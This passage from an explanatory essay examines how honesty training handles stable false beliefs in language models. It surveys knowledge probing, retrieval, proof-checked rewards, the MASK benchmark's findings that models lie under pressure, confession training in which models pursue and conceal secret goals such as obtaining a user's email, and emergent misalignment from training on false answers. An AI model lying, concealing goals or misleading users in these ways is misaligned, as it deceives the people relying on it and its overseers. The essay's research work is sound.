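Both rewards also pass on mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and the model gives the true answer with 95 percent confidence, it earns −0.90 instead of nearly 1, and training pushes it away from that answer.

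### Checking answers against the training text

Developers already have a huge collection of documents in the model's training text. Meta's 2024 technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes a step called knowledge probing that uses this text in place of an answer key.

1. Take a passage from the pre-training text.
2. Have the model write a factual question that the passage answers.
3. Sample several answers to the question without showing the passage.
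4. Have the model judge each answer against the passage, for correctness and for whether it is informative.
5. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, write a refusal and train the model to give it.

Unlike fine-tuning with semantic entropy, this procedure trains the model to refuse even when it repeats the same falsehood consistently. If the passage explains that astronauts could not see the Great Wall from the Moon, ten answers of "yes" all count as wrong and the model learns to decline. It also learns to decline when its wrong answers differ, as with the invented functions for the protein STARD10. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the procedure mainly requires computation for sampling and judging.

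The check works only if the passage is accurate. If the passage repeats the myth, the judge marks "yes" as correct and the error goes uncorrected. If 80 percent of the passages about the Wall's visibility are wrong, as in the earlier example, a randomly chosen one will confirm the model's error four times out of five. An old passage can also confirm an outdated fact. Meta acknowledged that pre-training text is not always consistent or correct, and it collected a limited set of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. It gave no separate results for the probing step, so the step's effect on stable errors is unknown.

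### Retrieval and the sources it finds

A system can also look for documents when a user asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection or the web and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. This can supply facts that changed after training without updating the model's weights. However, every question requires a search and a longer prompt, and the collection must be kept current.

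In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a small experiment by Tian and Rizoiu (2026) shows how far good evidence can override a learned falsehood. They trained a small Qwen model on Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the police, 183 people faced some kind of legal action, but only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The trained model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. When the prompt supplied the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers made this claim. Three of the 12 still gave a wrong number of charges, and one invented further legal categories.

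The experimenters chose the evidence in that test, whereas a search engine may return the misconception itself. Tian and Rizoiu recount that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers taken from misleading web pages. Reading more pages is a weak defence. If each page has an 80 percent chance of repeating a myth, at least two of three independent pages will repeat it about 90 percent of the time. Pages also copy one another, so ten may provide no more evidence than one. In the bushfire case, the single police statement was a better guide than any number of posts, but a search for "183" would have returned both.

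A model can also accept what it reads too readily, and misleading context can overturn even answers that it otherwise gives correctly in every sample. *Rethinking Hallucinations* reports that retrieval lowers error rates but adds inconsistency, because the form of the prompt affects what the system retrieves.

Some systems save time by searching only when the model seems unsure, and Ni and colleagues suggest using predicted confidence to decide when to search. If that confidence comes from agreement among the model's answers, a stable false answer never triggers a search. Catching such errors would require searching at least some of the time when the model is confident.

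### When a proof can decide

A proof checker's verdict does not depend on how many sources agree. *JURY-RL* uses a proof checker to decide whether to reward the most common answer to a mathematics problem. It handles each problem as follows:

1. The model answers eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A language model translates the problem and the candidate into a statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It makes up to eight attempts.
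3. Another model checks that the translation means the same as the original.
4. A third model tries up to sixteen times to write a proof, and Lean checks each attempt.
5. If a proof succeeds, every sample with the candidate answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0. If none does, a fallback reward applies.

The fallback slightly penalises the unproved candidate and favours the better-supported alternatives. Suppose five samples share a wrong answer and three give the right one. Under majority voting, the wrong samples would have an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. Under the fallback, these become −0.77 and +1.29, so training favours the right answer instead. But when the candidate is right and the prover fails to prove it, the same reversal trains the model against the right answer.

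If all eight samples give the same unproved answer, every reward is zero and training doesn't change the answer. Proof checking can therefore stop a common error from becoming universal, but it can't correct an error that all the samples already share. Checking more of the candidate answers would rarely help either. When the most common answer was wrong, all eight samples were wrong about four times in five, and checking the top two or three answers instead of one did not improve accuracy.

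With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 43.9 percent across nine benchmarks, the same as training with the answer key and better than the 41.4 percent from majority voting. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, however, it scored 13.75 percent, below the 18.33 percent from training with the answer key but above the 11.25 percent from majority voting.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement faithfully expresses the problem. The whole system approved 88 percent of the correct answers, and 84.5 percent of the answers it approved were correct. The paper attributes the false approvals mainly to translation into formal statements. A 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge approved 96.1 percent of the correct answers, but only 75.9 percent of the answers it approved were correct. Verification also slowed training, at first adding about 200 seconds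 to a step that otherwise took 100, though stored results reduced the delay as problems were repeated.

Even within mathematics, translation into Lean is not always possible. The system produced a valid Lean statement for 95 percent of the problems in MATH-500 but only two thirds of those in AIME 2025. Outside mathematics, running a program can test what it does, and a logic solver can settle a puzzle whose rules are fully stated, but most everyday facts cannot be formally proved.

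| Question | Can a proof settle it? | What a document would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3691 prime? | Yes, by dividing it by every prime up to 59 | A table of primes |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Only given measurements of the Wall, the distance and human eyesight | Those measurements, or an astronaut's account |
| Who first refused to give up a bus seat in the US civil rights movement? | No | A history detailed enough to mention Claudette Colvin |
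| What does STARD10 do? | No | Experimental results |
| Who is a country's president? | No | A recent report |

Proof can only partly settle whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. At that distance, an object ten metres wide spans about 1/11,000 of the smallest angle the human eye can resolve. A computer can check that arithmetic, but the measurements have to come from another source, and if one is false, a valid proof could reach a false conclusion.

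### Correcting the belief itself

Once a developer has found a stable falsehood, they still have to remove it. A document helps only while it is in the prompt. Tian and Rizoiu tested two ways to repair the model through further training. They first planted false facts, such as "Berlin is the capital of France," by training models on text that repeatedly stated them.

One attempted repair, further training on accurate text that did not mention the affected countries, did not make the falsehoods fade. In one experiment, the number of prompts that a Qwen model completed with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements did suppress the false answers. Removing a myth from future training data may therefore not be enough if the model has already learned it and nothing in the new data contradicts it.

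They then tested whether the model could use the corrected fact. In a game called Guess the Capital, a simple program must pick the capital of a given country from eight cities. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program always applies the same rule to the answers and can still find the capital if one answer is wrong, so a wrong choice must come from the model's answers.

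How accurate decisions were after correction depended on how the falsehood had entered the training text. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected model passed the usual test, preferring the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But the program then picked the right city in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from chance. Models that had never learned the falsehoods and received the same correction reached 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy fell only from 88.8 percent before correction to 82.7 percent after it.

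The near-chance result suggests that the model lost the ability to answer this kind of question about the affected countries, although it still completed "The capital of France is" correctly. It answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, and it also failed on questions that placed Paris and Berlin in the same group, where believing either one gives the same answer. The result does not mean that the model still believed Berlin was the capital, since the program chose the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards.

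This evidence comes from one model and three training runs, each with 11 planted capitals. In related experiments, false statements made up about a third of the training text, a far larger share than any natural myth would. With Llama and Gemma, correction also damaged models that had never learned the falsehoods, so the extra training can cause some of the damage.

The bushfire experiment shows another way an apparent repair can mislead. As training continued, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But the model often gave other figures that were also far too high, such as 133. When Tian and Rizoiu used the replies to decide whether the number of charges exceeded 50 or 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

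The claim that there were arson arrests was also more stable than its details. Of the 15 answers that made this claim, only seven gave the figure 183, and others gave 13 or 133. A method that groups answers by meaning would put these in different groups and could produce a high uncertainty estimate, even though they all share the same false claim. To measure how stable that claim is, a developer would have to separate it from the number and compare each across samples.

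## Whether a false but sincere answer is a failure of honesty

Correcting a stable false belief requires outside evidence and can damage the model, so it matters whether honesty training has to attempt it. If a model always says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and nothing in its activations favours the truth, it is saying what it believes, as far as a model believes anything. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what honesty training is meant to achieve.

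### The case for leaving sincere errors alone

If honesty is a match between statement and belief, a model that sincerely repeats a myth is being honest. It lacks knowledge, which better information could correct, such as a cleaner training set or an accurate document. Honesty training works on the link between what a model represents as true and what it writes, so it cannot supply missing facts such as the width of the Great Wall.

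Separating honesty from knowledge also makes measurements of honesty more accurate. A benchmark that counts true answers rewards knowledge, so a model that knew everything and lied only when lying benefited it could get a nearly perfect score. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They point to TruthfulQA, where scores later came to rise with model size, perhaps only because larger models know more.

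Honest reports are also most valuable where nobody has an answer key. A developer may want to ask a model whether it hid a flaw in the code it just wrote, and only the model may know. Where an answer key is wrong, training against it teaches a model to say what the graders expect instead of what it believes. A model with that habit might repeat fewer myths but be less reliable when asked about things only it knows.

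### The case for counting them

Users act on a model's answers and can't inspect its beliefs. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient no matter how the options were ordered, and a doctor who followed that advice would do the same harm whether or not the answer was sincere.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods. An honest system is guaranteed to be truthful only if it has no false beliefs, and they argue that enforcing honesty alone would leave a loophole they call strategic delusion. For example, a drug company could train a chatbot only on favourable accounts of its product. The chatbot would then sincerely tell patients that the drug is safe, even if it was not, and would pass an honesty test. People often excuse a sincere mistake because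 nobody chose the speaker's beliefs, but a developer chooses what a model learns from.

Evans and colleagues propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary AI systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Holding developers responsible for every falsehood would be too strict, because no current system can recognise all of them. Applying the standard doesn't require establishing what the model believed. If other current systems reject the claim about the Wall, repeating it counts as a negligent falsehood. The standard is lenient towards myths that every system shares, and there will be more of these if models' errors overlap more.

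Evans and colleagues also describe AI "lies" as falsehoods that are "actively selected for", so whether a falsehood counts as a lie depends more on the training process than on the model's state of mind. Majority-vote training nearly fits this description, because when a false answer is the most common one, training rewards it and makes it more common. However, it would reward a true answer in the same way, so it selects for agreement and only incidentally for falsehood.

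The belief-based account seems right about the word "honesty", but it does not excuse the methods in question. Fine-tuning with semantic entropy never compares a model's statements with its beliefs. It aims to reduce wrong answers, and its developers report success as a reduction in hallucination, so the wrong answers that remain are failures by that measure. It also uses stable errors as training targets. Developers who want to rely on the distinction between honesty and truthfulness need a method that measures honesty.

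### Scoring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren and colleagues built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to do this. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each goes through four steps.

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false, for instance while drafting a press statement. The prompt doesn't tell the model to lie.
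2. A neutral prompt asks about the same fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, two more questions ask about related details.
3. Another model converts each reply into a definite value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.
4. If the neutral answers are consistent, the shared answer counts as the model's belief. Software compares it with the statement made under pressure to score honesty, and with the true value to score accuracy.

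If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief on the matter and so cannot lie about it. The honesty score does not depend on whether the model's answer is true. A model that believes the Wall is visible from the Moon and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate. If pressure leads it to say the Wall is not visible, it has lied, even though the statement is true.

The table gives results for five of the 30 models, in percent. The "neither" column is calculated from the two before it and covers evasions, refusals and missing beliefs.

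| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lied at least once in ten runs | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Grok 2 held accurate beliefs about nearly three quarters of the facts and lied about 63 percent of them. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (correlation −0.60).

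The second correlation needs careful interpretation because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, which includes examples where a model has no belief or takes no clear position. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, has the best score, mainly because it rarely both has a belief and takes a clear position. When it did both, it lied 49 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Ren and colleagues excluded the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation stayed negative but became weaker, and on the stricter ten-run measure it disappeared. The data support their claim that scale does not make models more honest, but they give weaker support to the idea that it makes models less honest.

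As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statement had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of the clear cases. Always reporting a lie would have matched in about 67 percent of them, because that many were lies, so the check supports the benchmark's verdicts but is not decisive.

MASK also shows that honesty can change without a change in knowledge. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Later work on steering models' activations, such as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), also uses the benchmark to test honesty. Such improvements bring a model's statements closer to its beliefs, so they would not correct a myth that the model believes.

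### Whether agreement can define belief

Like semantic entropy, MASK relies on agreement among a model's answers. But it uses agreement only as evidence that the model believes the answer, and takes the truth from a separate label. If ten matching answers all repeat the same myth, MASK records the myth as the model's belief, so the objection that matching answers may be false does not apply to it.

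Three repetitions are a fairly weak test of a settled belief, though. A model that gives an answer 80 percent of the time will give it three times in a row in about half of all runs. If it answered a yes-or-no question at random, its three answers would match in one run out of four, and if it also guessed on the two related questions, all its answers would be consistent in about one run out of sixteen. If the model then gives the opposite answer under pressure, MASK may record a lie when the model was only undecided. The related questions help detect beliefs that depend on wording, as with the model that denied 3691 was prime but agreed that it had no factors other than 1 and itself.

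This definition has more trouble with a falsehood that a model tells consistently. If a developer trained a model to deny some fact in every context, including neutral ones, all its answers would agree, and MASK would classify the denial as a sincere belief. No test based only on answers can separate a perfectly consistent lie from an error, though examining the model's activations sometimes can. For example, Gemma-2-9B named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus while a probe on its activations ranked Volvo first, so its answers and activations point to different beliefs.

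A similar problem arises when a model's belief depends on context. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained accepted a false fact only when it appeared inside a tag in the prompt. Neutral questions asked without the tag would reveal a different belief from the one the model acts on when the tag is present. MASK is designed to avoid this by excluding prompts that offer new evidence, since such a prompt might change the model's belief instead of tempting the model to contradict it.

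Agreement works as a definition of belief if a model has no reason to mislead in the neutral condition and its answers carry over to related questions. A researcher can check both by varying the prompts. But varying the prompts doesn't reveal whether a settled belief is correct, so it can't show whether agreement is a sign of truth.

### Teaching a model to admit its mistakes

An experiment on confession suggests that the difference between belief and truth also matters in training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wanted models to disclose hidden goals when questioned. They wrote 385 high-school questions and made two short dialogues from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies accurately. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 dialogues, including the wrong answers, so it learned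 both to make mistakes and to admit them.

The habit carried over to tasks far removed from trivia. In the test tasks, the model had instructions to pursue a secret goal, such as obtaining a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and to conceal it. Li and colleagues scored how well its replies to a direct question revealed whether it had a secret goal. Their measure, F1, combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of detections that are correct, and it rose from 0 to 0.98. Some of that increase may reflect weaker obedience, because the model's compliance with system instructions that conflicted with the user's fell from 72 to 61 percent.

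On easy questions, the model's beliefs are nearly always true. To separate belief from truth, Li and colleagues took questions from Humanity's Last Exam that the model had answered wrongly in all ten attempts, giving the same false answer at least 70 percent of the time. They trained one version of the model to judge its answers by the answer key and another to judge them by its own apparent belief.

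| Answer in the dialogue | Target when the key decides | Target when belief decides |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall is not visible (true) | "Yes, my answer was true" | "No, my answer was false" |
| The Wall is visible (the model's usual answer) | "No, my answer was false" | "Yes, my answer was true" |

Honesty mostly stopped spreading to hidden goals when the admissions were based on the answer key, but much but not all of that spread returned when they were based on the model's beliefs. Every admission in the belief-based set was factually wrong, yet that set did more to make the model disclose its goals than a set in which every admission was right. Li and colleagues conclude that the method depends more on whether admissions match the model's beliefs than on whether they are true.

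This is the best experimental support for leaving sincere errors out of honesty training. A model trained to call its settled belief false, and to call an answer it rejects true, may be learning to say what the trainer wants. In another result that fits this reading, honesty spread less when Li and colleagues reversed a random 10 percent of the admissions in their original data. If a tenth of a developer's training questions concerned stable errors, training the model to match the answer key could have a similar effect, because about a tenth of the admissions would be the reverse of what the model believes.

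The evidence comes from one model, and the questions are unusual. Questions that a strong model always misses are more likely to have faulty answer keys, so some of the "true" admissions were probably false by any standard. Giving the same answer to an expert question seven times out of ten is also weaker evidence of belief than answering "yes" about the Wall every time.

A 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li complicates the explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 to confess either wrong answers it had given itself or ones it had never given, using the same questions for both. Training on its own mistakes helped less. Under instructions to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, the gap between the model's confession rates after wrong and right answers was 48 points when it had trained on answers it never gave, but only 5 when it had trained on its own, about the same as with no training.

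The model may have believed its own mistakes, so that confessing them contradicted what it believed. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing mistakes the model made rarely, with an average probability of 0.13, with mistakes it made often, at 0.65. Both sets produced nearly the same disclosure of hidden goals, and much less than the unfamiliar errors did. This does not overturn the earlier result, in which all the key-based admissions contradicted a dominant answer, but it suggests that admissions that match the model's beliefs are not enough for honesty to spread.

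Chaurasia and colleagues also measured how often models gave wrong answers after being taught to make mistakes. On SimpleQA questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, the model trained on unfamiliar errors was wrong 48 percent of the time, a model trained with the original recipe 43 percent, and the model trained on its own errors 11 percent, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. The recipe that best promoted confession therefore made the model much less truthful, and the researchers consider it suitable only for auditing, not for a model that serves users.

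### Training against what a model believes

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reported a more serious side effect. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The new study tested whether fine-tuning on false but harmless answers could do the same, and whether the effect depends on how strongly the model disbelieves those answers.

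Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had models write wrong answers and then repeatedly make them worse, and sorted the results into five levels. For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest answer is Madrid, and the most extreme is that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level and tested it on unrelated questions designed to reveal misaligned behaviour.

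After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4 percent of the model's test answers were misaligned, compared with over 60 percent after training on the most severely wrong answers. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the training answers less probability relative to the correct ones, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The trained models kept most of their general knowledge. They wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the true answer more probability in multiple-choice tests, so they were apparently saying things they did not believe.

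But the levels differ in more than disbelief. A tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico is absurd as well as false, and a model that learns to give such answers may be learning to act like someone careless or mocking. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used more realistic data that changed one fact at a time, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly held to be true and compared two ways of generating the false training answers.

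- **Instructed**: the model writing the answers had orders to answer incorrectly on this topic and never admit that the claim was false.
- **Immersive**: that model instead received a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true, and was told that it knew this to be so.

They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model was trained only on questions and answers. They then used a probe to measure how far the model still internally ranked the true version above the false one. Among the models trained on instructed answers, the more the true belief remained, the more misaligned the model was, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. Immersive training usually replaced the old belief more fully, and it caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Matched training on the true facts left misalignment at the base rate.

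Screening the data would not have given a warning. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of the answers in any false-fact dataset, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2 percent. Both flagged more than three quarters of the plainly harmful advice.

The correlation across 12 facts does not prove that the surviving belief causes the misalignment. The two kinds of training text also differed enough in wording that a simple word-count classifier could tell them apart 89 percent of the time. The instructed answers scored higher on a measure of sycophancy too, perhaps because the model that wrote them was following an instruction.

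### What this means for correcting a myth

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a false one. If so, training a model on "No, the Wall is not visible" could carry the same risk as training it on a false referendum result. This would affect the methods that use outside labels to write new answers, including R-Tuning, which would add "I am unsure" to the correct answer about the Wall.

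But they never trained a model on a true correction of a false belief, because they dropped every fact that the original model did not already believe. The argument extends their results to the opposite case, where there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A true correction fits other things the model knows, such as the Wall's width, and the model has probably also read that its false belief is a myth. In the single-fact experiment, models that came to accept the new claim were the least misaligned.

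An isolated fact, such as the function of STARD10, has less support of this kind, so a bare correction might teach the model to recite an answer without accepting it. Tian and Rizoiu's correction experiment shows that a model can complete the corrected sentence and still fail to use the fact. A developer could instead train on documents that explain why the old claim is wrong, similar to the immersive condition, and then check the belief with neutral and related questions. Sutradhar and Roger found that documents treating a claim as true can remove most of the internal signs that it is false, so this approach could also entrench an error if the label is wrong.

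A model trained to abstain avoids asserting an answer it rejects, but it can still fall short of the strict definition of honesty. If it firmly believes the myth, "I don't know" misreports its state, even though MASK would count the reply as an evasion and not a lie. Rewards for calibrated confidence raise a milder form of the same problem, since they lower the confidence a model states but may not lower the confidence it acts on. *Knowingly Wrong* used only supervised fine-tuning and tested neither approach.

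A straightforward experiment, not yet run, would be to collect myths that a model repeats in every sample and train separate copies of the model on corrections without explanations, corrections with explanations, and abstentions. Researchers could then measure how strongly each copy's activations still represent the myths and how each copy behaves on unrelated questions. Until someone does this, the possible side effects justify testing corrected models more widely, but not leaving a known falsehood in place when users may act on it.
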